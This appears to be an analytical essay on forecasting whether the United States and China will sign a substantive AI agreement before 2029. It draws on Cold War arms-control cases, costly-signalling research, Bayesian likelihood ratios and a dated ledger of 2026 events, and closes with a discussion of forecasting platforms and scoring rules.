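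Sechser thinks the main problem with American signals is that they are too clear. In 2011 President Obama said that he would not send ground troops to Libya, and Muammar Qaddafi believed him. A government's efforts to avoid a cost can therefore reveal more than the costs it accepts. A government that praised AI limits but insisted from the start that it would never let foreigners see its data centres would be showing its rival how committed it was to them.

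### The hotline and the test ban, 1961–63

On 26 September 1961, President Kennedy signed the law that created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a permanent body to prepare and help negotiate arms agreements. Less than two years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, so in hindsight the agency looks like an early sign of the treaty.

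It would have been hard to see it that way at the time. Earlier that month the Soviet Union had resumed testing in the atmosphere, ending an informal pause of almost three years, and the United States had resumed testing underground. Supporters saw the agency as proof that Washington was serious about negotiating, while conservative critics feared it would be a lobby for disarmament inside the government. Both groups were arguing about American intentions, but an agreement also depended on Soviet intentions.

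The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lasted until 1999, through years of progress and years of deadlock. From 1983 to 1987 its director was Kenneth Adelman, a well-known sceptic about arms control treaties. The agency's existence was therefore little evidence of progress, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. But its staff gave American negotiators expertise they could use when a president wanted a treaty.

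The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did more to change what both leaders wanted. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow two or three foreign inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for secret underground tests. Soviet officials had long treated inspection as a cover for spying, so the offer was a real concession. The Americans wanted eight to ten and later came down to seven. Khrushchev had understood from American contacts that about three would be enough, so he felt misled and took the refusal as bad faith.

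On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He gave up little by this, because his government had finished a long series of such tests the previous autumn. Khrushchev nevertheless told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by a US president since Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

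Khrushchev's July proposal was the most informative of these signals because it conceded the point that had stalled the talks, but it came only five weeks before the treaty. The agency came 22 months before the treaty and revealed almost nothing. Forecasters may face the same trade-off with AI, because a government has little reason to make its most revealing concession until a deal is close.

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the same summer. They signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and an annex specified the cable route, the equipment and how they would share the costs. The line opened 71 days later, on 30 August. After a similar interval in 2026, the US–China incident channel still had no published procedures.

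The hotline and the test ban both followed from the Cuban missile crisis, which had shown how slowly messages travelled and how dangerous that was. The hotline did not cause the test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to improve the hotline in July 1984, when their main nuclear arms talks had been suspended for more than six months. An agreement to improve crisis communication is therefore weak evidence that limits will follow.

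### Gorbachev's moratorium and the INF Treaty, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda, noting that Soviet scientists had just completed a series of tests. That was a fair reading of the first few months. But Gorbachev extended the pause several times, until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

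A testing pause sacrifices almost nothing in its first month but a lot if the other side keeps testing for a year and a half, so a forecaster should have given Gorbachev's moratorium more weight each time he renewed it. It still did not lead to a test ban, because the Reagan administration wanted to test new weapons and check old ones regardless of what it thought of Gorbachev's motives.

Gorbachev's acceptance of inspection was harder to dismiss. In July 1986 he let scientists from an American campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. That September, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors check military activities on its territory. Soviet governments had resisted such inspections for decades, and a government with forces to hide would have had good reason to keep resisting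 them.

Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed on deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, but the talks collapsed over American plans for missile defence. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to those plans. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, and each side's inspectors watched the other.

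Andrew Kydd uses this period to illustrate a theory of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A state can prove it is trustworthy by making a concession so large that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it. Smaller concessions don't prove this, because a state planning to exploit its rival would make them too.

On this account, Gorbachev's first gestures were too small to convince people who distrusted him, but the larger ones worked. These included the lopsided cuts in the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and his promise in December 1988 to cut Soviet forces by 500,000. The last two came after the treaty, so American leaders signed it before most of the reassurance had happened. In April 1987, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger were still warning publicly that the proposed deal could weaken Western Europe's defences. A forecaster who waits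 for two rivals to trust each other before predicting an agreement may therefore predict it too late.

Some historians and political scientists doubt that the Soviet concessions revealed a trustworthy government. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth stress that the Soviet economy could no longer support the military competition. If so, even a hostile Soviet government might have retreated for a while. The same doubt would arise if China offered to limit AI training while it was short of chips. The offer could still lead to an agreement, but it would reveal less about what China would do once it had more chips.

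People in Washington also watched different signals. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders relied heavily on their own impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. Reagan could therefore change his mind about Gorbachev before his intelligence analysts did. The signals that matter most for an AI agreement may be ones that Trump and Xi notice in private and analysts never see.

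### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1969–72

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and added toxins the following February. The United States backed the declaration by destroying its stockpiles, but it gave up less than it appeared to. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones, and giving them up might discourage poorer countries from acquiring them.

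At first the Soviet Union insisted that any treaty cover chemical as well as biological weapons. It dropped that demand in March 1971, and by August the two superpowers had submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but created no inspection body. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

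The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons. They assumed that the Americans were hiding their own work better.

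Nixon's signal was accurate, and an agreement followed, but the people running the Soviet programme did not believe the signal. A forecaster could have correctly predicted a treaty and still been badly wrong to expect Soviet restraint. The convention would also have counted as a substantive agreement, because it prohibited something that one side would otherwise have done, and which that side did anyway. Leaving out verification makes an agreement easier to reach, partly because governments that intend to cheat can sign it.

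### Talks and restraint that led nowhere

Encouraging signals came before all three treaties, but their likelihood ratio also depends on how often similar signals were not followed by a treaty. The table lists nine sets of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, some of which included other countries. The list is incomplete, but any talks that had begun could qualify, however they ended.

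| Subject | Talks began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | October 1958 | Limited ban signed August 1963 |
| Strategic weapons (SALT I) | November 1969 | Agreements signed May 1972 |
| Strategic weapons (SALT II) | November 1972 | Signed June 1979, never ratified |
| Troops in central Europe | October 1973 | Ended February 1989 without agreement |
| Large underground tests | June 1974 | Signed July 1974, in force December 1990 |
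| All nuclear tests | October 1977 | Ended 1980 without agreement |
| Anti-satellite weapons | June 1978 | Ended 1979 without agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | INF Treaty signed December 1987 |
| Strategic weapons (START) | June 1982 | Treaty signed July 1991 |

Six of the nine led to a signed agreement, but only one did so within 27 months, the time between the first US–China exchange on AI in September 2026 and the start of 2029. That was the 1974 treaty on large underground tests, which allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The count depends on the starting date used. The final round of talks on the 1963 test ban took less than a month, but it followed nearly five years of argument about inspections.

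The troop talks show that governments can keep meeting for reasons other than reaching an agreement. Diplomats from NATO and the Warsaw Pact met in Vienna for more than 15 years, and for much of that time could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. Western governments could tell their legislatures not to withdraw troops while negotiations continued, and neither side wanted the blame for ending them. Successor talks produced a treaty on conventional forces in November 1990, after communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe.

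Unilateral restraint has a mixed record too. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and put off production of the neutron bomb in 1978, and the Soviet Union made no comparable cut in return. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov pledged not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, but no treaty followed. But in the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered within days with similar steps. They never put these cuts in a treaty, so a forecaster counting agreements would record a failure even though both arsenals shrank.

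### Treaties that ask for little

Most governments keep most of the treaties they sign. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why this may be less reassuring than it sounds. They measure the *depth* of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States prefer shallow treaties, which they can keep without trying. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger enforcement.

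If a country plans to train eight very large AI models next year and signs a treaty that caps the number at ten, it will comply without changing its plans. Its signature shows only that it expected to stay within the cap. If the cap were five, the signature would mean much more, but the country would also be more tempted to hide three models.

The 1963 test ban was fairly shallow for the two superpowers, since both moved their testing underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before. The Biological Weapons Convention was shallower still for the United States, because Nixon had already given up the weapons, but it was deep for the Soviet Union, which cheated in the absence of inspectors. The INF Treaty was deep for both countries, and they backed it with inspections. The United States much later accused Russia of violating it and withdrew in 2019.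 A forecaster therefore has to judge a treaty's depth separately for each country.

Even when signatories behave better than other countries, the treaty may not be the reason. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict everyday international payments were less likely to do so. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before they made this promise, so the ones that signed already differed from the rest. Once she allowed for differences that researchers could not observe directly, she found that the treaty itself had little effect.

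Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal. They matched each signatory with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that signing made a difference. Matching can only account for recorded characteristics, so a hidden difference in willingness could remain. Von Stein's method handles hidden differences but depends on stronger assumptions about how governments decide to sign. The dispute shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a treaty from the effect of the kind of government that joins it.

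The two views often lead to the same forecast. Suppose 80% of signatories and 30% of other countries keep their payments free of restrictions. A country's signature is then useful evidence about its future conduct, whether the treaty caused the gap or merely attracted countries that were going to behave well. The forecasts differ when a reluctant country signs under pressure. Its behaviour should improve if treaties constrain, but if they only screen, it will probably go on much as before, and the 80% rate will be a poor guide to what it does.

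A state's compliance with a shallow agreement is even weaker evidence that it would accept a deeper one. If Washington and Beijing faithfully shared information about AI accidents for two years, that would still be little evidence of whether either would accept a cap on training.

### How observers read costly signals

A signal can separate sincere governments from insincere ones and still fail to persuade the government it is meant for. Historical cases are a poor way to study this because, as *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) notes, the effect of a costly signal is almost always mixed up with the effects of other signals sent before it or at the same time. Gorbachev's moratorium, for instance, came with speeches, summits and new proposals. In an experiment, a researcher can vary the signal while holding the rest constant.

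In Quek's game, determined players sank costs but their opponents took no notice. Similarly, a government might accept a painful inspection to prove its good faith, get no response, and conclude that its rival is hostile. The rival may not have seen the inspection as a costly signal. Forecasters should therefore ask separately what an act reveals about its sender and whether the other government is likely to notice.

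Observers' existing beliefs also affect how they respond to costly signals. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals pushed opinion further apart, because the people who changed their minds most were those who least needed reassurance. Standard theory implies that a costly concession should bring trusting and distrustful people closer together.

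Analysts' estimates can move further apart after the same concession because they disagree about how costly it was, not just because they started with different views. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that China is sincere and another thinks there is a 20% chance. If both give a Chinese concession a likelihood ratio of 3, their estimates rise to 75% and 43%, and the gap barely changes, from 30 points to 32. If the more distrustful analyst considers the concession less costly and gives it a ratio of only 1.2, that analyst's estimate rises to just 23%, and the gap grows to 52 points.

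The experiments tested members of the public, and diplomats with years of experience may read signals differently. Researchers have also tested reassuring signals much less often than hostile ones, according to *Quick on the Draw*, an experimental study of how Americans judge other states' intentions. The study found that people see costly signals as credible only under certain conditions.

Forecasters can check themselves for the same bias by imagining that the other government had done the same thing. An analyst who gives a ratio of 2 when Washington opens a laboratory to inspectors, but 1.1 when Beijing does, should be able to name a difference in what the two governments gave up. For example, Beijing might have shown inspectors only a laboratory that it was about to close.

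## Assigning weights and updating the forecast

Two analysts who disagree about a concession can compare the probabilities behind their ratios and see how much the difference changes the forecast. Nobody can measure those probabilities precisely, but writing them down makes mistakes easier to find.

### Signals that appear and signals that don't

Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio is the odds form of Bayes' rule. If *A* stands for an agreement before the deadline and *E* for an observation, the rule is

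odds of *A* after seeing *E* = odds of *A* before × P(*E* if *A*) ÷ P(*E* if not *A*).

If *E* has not appeared by the date the forecaster expected, the ratio becomes the probability of its absence given *A*, divided by the probability of its absence given not *A*.

The table applies the rule to a forecast of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. All its probabilities are assumptions.

| Observation | Probability if an agreement is coming | Probability if none is | Ratio and new forecast if it appears | Ratio and new forecast if it doesn't |
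|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on AI risk | 60% | 50% | 1.2, 6% | 0.8, 4% |
| Funded joint inspection | 30% | 5% | 6, 24% | 0.74, 3.7% |
| Very expensive domestic testing programme | 95% | 90% | 1.06, 5.3% | 0.5, 2.6% |

The testing programme costs far more than the joint statement but raises the forecast less, because governments would almost always fund it, whether or not they were heading for an agreement. A signal's cost matters only if it changes the likelihood ratio. But cancelling the programme would cut the forecast by almost half, because few governments heading for an agreement would cancel it.

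The average of the possible updated forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current forecast. Before the date for joint inspection arrives, the forecaster's chance of seeing it is 5% × 30% + 95% × 5%, or about 6%. The forecast therefore has a 6% chance of rising to 24% and a 94% chance of falling to 3.7%, for a weighted average of 5%. A forecaster who expects next year's news to raise the forecast on average should raise it now.

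### Heuer's test of diagnostic evidence

Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, made the same argument without equations in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He called evidence *diagnostic* if it helps an analyst choose between explanations. A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but it is little help in deciding which illness.

Heuer advised analysts to write the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then compare each piece of evidence with every explanation before moving to the next. Without this method, people tend to pick a favourite explanation and collect whatever fits it.

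His method is useful here because "no agreement" covers several situations. Governments may want fewer AI accidents but no limits, or they may want only enough goodwill to protect trade. The probabilities below are again assumptions.

| Observation | Heading for limits | Want fewer accidents only | Want goodwill for trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders praise AI safety | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Each side names an office for the incident channel | 60% | 50% | 10% |
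| Each side pays for joint inspection | 30% | 7% | 2% |

Suppose that in the cases without an agreement, 60% of governments want fewer accidents and 40% want goodwill. If the first group names offices 50% of the time and the second 10%, the chance of named offices without an agreement is 60% × 50% + 40% × 10%, or 34%. Governments heading for limits name offices 60% of the time, so the ratio is 1.8. An analyst who compared them only with governments seeking goodwill would get a ratio of 6.

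Heuer's method does not guarantee better forecasts. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just been trained in the method with analysts who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Correcting estimates that didn't add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts helped much more, together cutting the error by 61%. A forecaster could therefore use Heuer's table to choose the evidence and ask several colleagues for the probabilities.

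### Ranking the observations

The next table ranks kinds of observation by how much they should raise the odds of a US–China agreement. For acts that require both governments, the ranking applies only if both take part.

| Observation | Ratio | Reason | How easily reversed | When it appears | Basis for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name for an institute or the technology | 0.95–1.05 | Governments rename things for many reasons | In a day | Any time | Three cases |
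| Speech or interview | 1.0–1.2 | It usually pleases somebody at little cost | In a day | Any time | Mostly judgement |
| New money for domestic testing | 1.0–1.3 | Testing is useful without an agreement | At the next budget | Years before an agreement | Judgement |
| Joint statement, or talks that meet on time | 1.0–1.4 | Governments that want only goodwill do both | By not meeting again | Years before | Historical cases |
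| Named staff and alert thresholds for a joint channel | 1.3–2.5 | They help anyone who wants fewer accidents | In weeks | A year or more before | Mostly judgement |
| Long pause in development that a rival does not match | 1.5–4 | The sacrifice grows every month | In a day, with some embarrassment | Months or years before | A few cases |
| Money and staff for joint inspection | 3–8 | They have few uses without an agreement | In about a year | Perhaps a year before | Judgement |
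| Foreign inspectors at a country's own developers | 8–30 | They could find a secret training run | With difficulty, since inspectors remember what they saw | Months before, or after signing | A few cases |
| Steps to ratify or carry out an agreed text | 30 or more | Leaders rarely spend votes on a text they mean to drop | With difficulty once a law passes | Usually after signing | Historical cases |

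No study has measured these ratios, so the ranges are judgements, and the evidence concerns only their order. The US–Soviet record supports placing talks and hotlines low, because governments often held talks or improved hotlines without agreeing to limits. It also supports placing inspection high, because Soviet leaders resisted it for decades and accepted it in the 18 months before the INF Treaty. However, the evidence on inspection comes from one government in one period, when its economy was in trouble.

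The evidence on speeches is less direct. Public statements had the least effect on American officials during the Berlin Crisis, but that shows how officials reacted, not whether the statements were accurate. The rankings of domestic budgets and joint inspection funding are based mostly on the theory, because governments have not yet funded joint inspection of AI.

Ratification steps deserve the lowest weight only for some questions, such as whether the two countries will *sign* an agreement, because they usually come too late to help. They are among the best evidence available on whether an agreement will be in force. The United States signed the SALT II treaty but never ratified it, and the treaty never entered into force.

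The forecaster has to work out a separate ratio, below 1, for a refusal. Rejecting foreign inspectors is only weak evidence against an agreement if most governments that eventually reach one would also reject them at first.

### Recording expected signals in advance

Heuer's last step was to list future events that would show the analysis was going wrong. Forecasters who do this before the news arrives can't later decide that a missing signal never mattered.

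Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, did something similar in a workshop on AI policy. According to Metaculus, the organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, and specialists and professional forecasters then looked for the actions most likely to lead towards the good ones. Someone forecasting a single agreement needs only a short list with dates. The probabilities in this one are assumed.

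| Expected signal | Date | If an agreement is coming | If none is | Ratio if it appears | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials hold the November AI exchange | 30 November 2026 | 80% | 59% | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| Both governments' accounts of the Miami meeting mention AI | 31 December 2026 | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Each side names an office for the incident channel | 30 June 2027 | 60% | 34% | 1.8 | 0.61 |
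| The two sides fund joint inspection | 31 December 2027 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
| One side admits foreign inspectors to an AI developer | 30 June 2028 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |

The Miami meeting is the G20 summit in December 2026, where The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again.

Inspectors at a developer would be strong evidence that governments are heading for an agreement. Their absence would lower the forecast only a little, because even governments heading for one would probably not have admitted inspectors yet. Holding the November exchange would be mildly encouraging, but a confirmed failure to hold it would roughly halve the odds.

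The list can also cover who attends. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. That contrast may be overstated, since the official attendance list did include China's science ministry. If both governments sent people who test models to the next meeting, the forecaster could give that meeting a ratio near the top of its range.

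### A ledger for September to December 2026

The ledger is used to forecast whether the United States and China will sign a substantive agreement before 1 January 2029. An agreement counts only if both governments publicly acknowledge it. Good Judgment Open (2025), another forecasting site, set the same condition for a question about a US–China trade agreement, but it also accepted a joint statement, which would be too loose here. The acknowledgement requirement would exclude Bessent's report on military AI, since the Chinese account of the meeting did not include such an agreement.

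The starting forecast is 9%, from 144 people on Metaculus in early June 2026. US–Soviet history gives a similar figure of 11%, because one of nine sets of talks produced a signed agreement within 27 months. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

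| Date | Event | Ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Starting point | – | 9.0% |
| 21–26 September | Washington summit: AI dialogue and incident channel | 1.1 | 9.8% |
| 29 September–4 October | White House accord, "super intelligence" order and new task force | 1.0 | 9.8% |
| 30 September | Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command | 0.95 | 9.4% |
| 12 October | White House plans to take staff from the US testing centre, which has published nothing since June | 0.8 | 7.6% |
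| October | UK Budget gives the AI Security Institute more money | 1.0 | 7.6% |
| 2–3 November | US and Chinese militaries discuss crisis communication | 1.0 | 7.6% |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | 1.1 | 8.3% |
| 10 November | Bessent's speech promotes the dialogue and channel | 1.0 | 8.3% |
| 16 November | US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips | 0.82 | 6.9% |
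| 19–20 November | Shenzhen summit: remarks on human control and guardrails | 1.1 | 7.6% |
| 27 November | AI exchange due; result unknown | 1.0 | 7.6% |
| 1 December | Six months have passed without an agreement | 0.95 | 7.2% |
| December | Trump and Xi due to meet in Miami | Not yet scored | 7.2% |

The September line combines several news stories. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks on AI during the trade negotiations on 21 September. *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials then announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. Both governments published their texts on the 26th. Officials had probably prepared all of this together. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) describes a package that also covered tariffs, drugs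 and Iran, so either government may have accepted the AI items to get something else.

For a related reason, the military talks get no extra weight. UA.News reports that the September summit produced a promise to finish a memorandum on crisis communication, so the November meeting was a small step towards carrying it out.

A forecaster can group events that happen weeks apart, such as the talks and the chip rule. If the forecaster has already entered a ratio of 1.1 for the talks, and judges that the talks and the tighter chip controls together warrant 0.9, the ratio for the chip rule is 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82. This is the ratio for the chip rule given that the forecaster already knew about the talks.

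*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command as a way to expand the use of AI and drones. The announcement is evidence against limits on military AI but is compatible with a cap on training commercial models, so its ratio is only slightly below 1.

The election has a modest positive weight because Congress might have to approve or fund an agreement. Democrats had already introduced a bill that would pause work on every AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Heffernan (2026), who strongly opposes the bill in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, reports that in November it had 12 House co-sponsors, all Democrats, but had not received a hearing or vote. But Trump still has to sign any agreement, and many members who want to restrain AI also distrust China.

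In Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Bessent all commented on the same meeting, so their remarks share a line. According to Frudd, Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". On 28 November, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

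The December line for elapsed time assumes that 5% of the agreements signed before 2029 would be signed by then. The figure would be nearly 20% if agreements were equally likely in every month, but it is lower because governments usually make their decisive concessions late. Six quiet months at the start should therefore lower the forecast less than six in 2028.

### Scoring the exchange on 27 November

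In the earlier example, the chip rule left China with an 80% chance of attending the exchange if it was willing to accept limits and a 50% chance if it wasn't. China must be willing if an agreement is coming. If none is coming, it might still be willing in 30% of cases, which puts its chance of attending at 30% × 80% + 70% × 50%, or 59%.

A confirmed meeting would then raise the forecast from 7.2% to 9.6%, and a confirmed failure to meet would lower it to 3.7%.

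Silence from both governments would fall between the two. Suppose they publish an account of 70% of such meetings within a week, and in that week say nothing about 90% of the meetings they miss. A week of silence then has a probability of 42% if an agreement is coming and about 55% if none is. The ratio is 0.77, which lowers the forecast to 5.7%. The forecaster has to check both governments' websites before entering that figure, because newspapers may not report an account that the governments have published.

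### Weaker and stronger ratios

Another forecaster could reasonably choose different ratios. One way to test how much the choice matters is to replace every ratio with its square root, which weakens it, or with its square, which strengthens it. A ratio of 0.8 becomes about 0.9 or 0.64. The line for elapsed time stays the same in each version below.

| Version | Forecast on 1 December |
|---|---|
| Ratios as in the ledger | 7.2% |
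| All ratios weaker | 7.9% |
| All ratios stronger | 6.1% |
| Encouraging events stronger, discouraging ones weaker | 11.6% |
| Encouraging events weaker, discouraging ones stronger | 4.0% |

Giving all the evidence more or less weight hardly changes the forecast, because the encouraging and discouraging events partly cancel out, but favouring one kind over the other changes it a lot. People who disagree about the forecast should therefore compare how they weighted the chip rule and the Shenzhen remarks before they argue about how sensitive forecasts should be in general.

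The final forecast also depends on the prior. With a prior of 5%, the same ledger ends at 4.0%, so the choice between two reasonable priors changes the forecast more than four months of summits, speeches and chip rules do.

### Errors that a record can reveal

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make when forecasting from headlines. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented Bessent's speech as the launch of a dialogue that the governments had announced in September. Suppose a forecaster entered a ratio of 1.1 for each of four September and November stories about the dialogue, and for each of the three leaders' remarks in Shenzhen. The ledger would end at 11.2% instead of 7.2%, even though nothing more had happened.

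Leaving out the Pentagon, testing centre and chip rule entries would have almost the same effect, giving 11.1%. Making both mistakes would give 16.8%.

| Error | How it appears in the record |
|---|---|
| Counting one promise several times | Several entries trace back to the same meeting or quotation |
| Forgetting the cases without an agreement | Notes explain why an event fits an agreement but give no second probability |
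| Weighing events by their cost | The largest budgets have the largest ratios, whoever benefits from them |
| Ignoring contrary signals | Almost every entry is above 1 |
| Ignoring missing signals | The forecast stays still during quiet months, and no expected signal has a date |
| Treating unknown as missed | A ratio below 1 has no source from after the due date |
| Using evidence the prior already includes | An entry is older than the starting forecast |
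| Changing the question | A hotline counts towards "limits", or the deadline moves |

Recording only one entry per meeting can also hide new evidence. If Trump and Xi had published alert thresholds in Shenzhen, the forecaster should have entered the thresholds separately from any friendly remarks, because a government could easily make such remarks without publishing thresholds.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

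A forecaster can compare a private ledger with public forecasts, but most of these are old, have few participants or cover a different question. In June 2026, when the forecast for the question about limiting frontier AI before 2029 was 9%, 110 people on Metaculus gave a 5% chance to a US–China treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030. The later deadline should raise the probability, so forecasters presumably thought a signed treaty on that subject would be considerably harder to get than an "agreement".

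The gap between forecasts for being *party* to an AI treaty and for having *signed* one is smaller than copies from different dates suggest. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a 2025 collection, shows both forecasts for 2030 at the same moment, with a 16% chance of being party and a 26% chance of having signed. An older Metaculus copy had put signing at 35%, so about half of the apparent 19-point gap came from the difference in dates. The remaining ten points may reflect ratification, but only 22 and 26 people had answered the two questions.

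Conditional questions are the nearest thing to asking forecasters for a likelihood ratio. On Metaculus, 11 forecasters put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, or forced its sale, and at 5% if it didn't. If they thought a ban or forced sale had an even chance, their overall forecast was 3%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 0.33 for a ban or forced sale and about 1.7 for neither. That is a very strong reaction to a dispute over one app, and a group this small may not have thought hard about the difference between 1% and 5%.

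Small markets can mislead even when their rules are good. Manifold's question about a shared US–China safety benchmark showed 25%, but nobody had traded on it, and the forecast written underneath was 7%. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI singularity props* gave a 6% chance to a US–China agreement restricting frontier research before 2027. If the monthly chance implied by that figure continued, the probability of an agreement before 2029 would be about 20%, more than twice the Metaculus figure. Traders have little reason to correct a price of 6%, because doing so would tie up their money for months for a small return.

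Other markets measure announcements. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* had seven traders and $72 of trading in May 2026. Any definitive announcement by the deadline counted, even if the channel never opened. A forecaster could use such a price to estimate how surprising a summit promise was, but not how likely the two countries were to accept limits.

### How scoring works

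The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. If no agreement comes by 2029, a forecast of 7.2% scores 0.005 and one of 16.8% scores 0.028.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, its baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and higher is better.

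| Forecast of an agreement | Baseline score if none comes | Baseline score if one comes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 89 | −280 |
| 16.8% | 73 | −157 |

Under both systems, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who exaggerates to look bold scores better if the unlikely event happens but worse on average.

A single score is weak evidence of skill, especially when the question was easy. For the part of the treaty question that ended in 2025, Metaculus gives the community a baseline score of 98.2, which corresponds to a forecast of about 1%. Hardly anyone expected a treaty by then. The site's peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, was only 1.0.

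The question about 2029 will also produce only one result, too late to correct the method. The dated signals can provide results sooner. At a forecast of 7.2%, the assumed probabilities for named offices imply a 36% chance that both governments will name one by June 2027. If forecasters record 20 such predictions and signals rated at 36% appear half the time, they need to revise their ratios. Most of the correction would be to the probabilities for cases without an agreement, because those cases make up 93% of the forecast.
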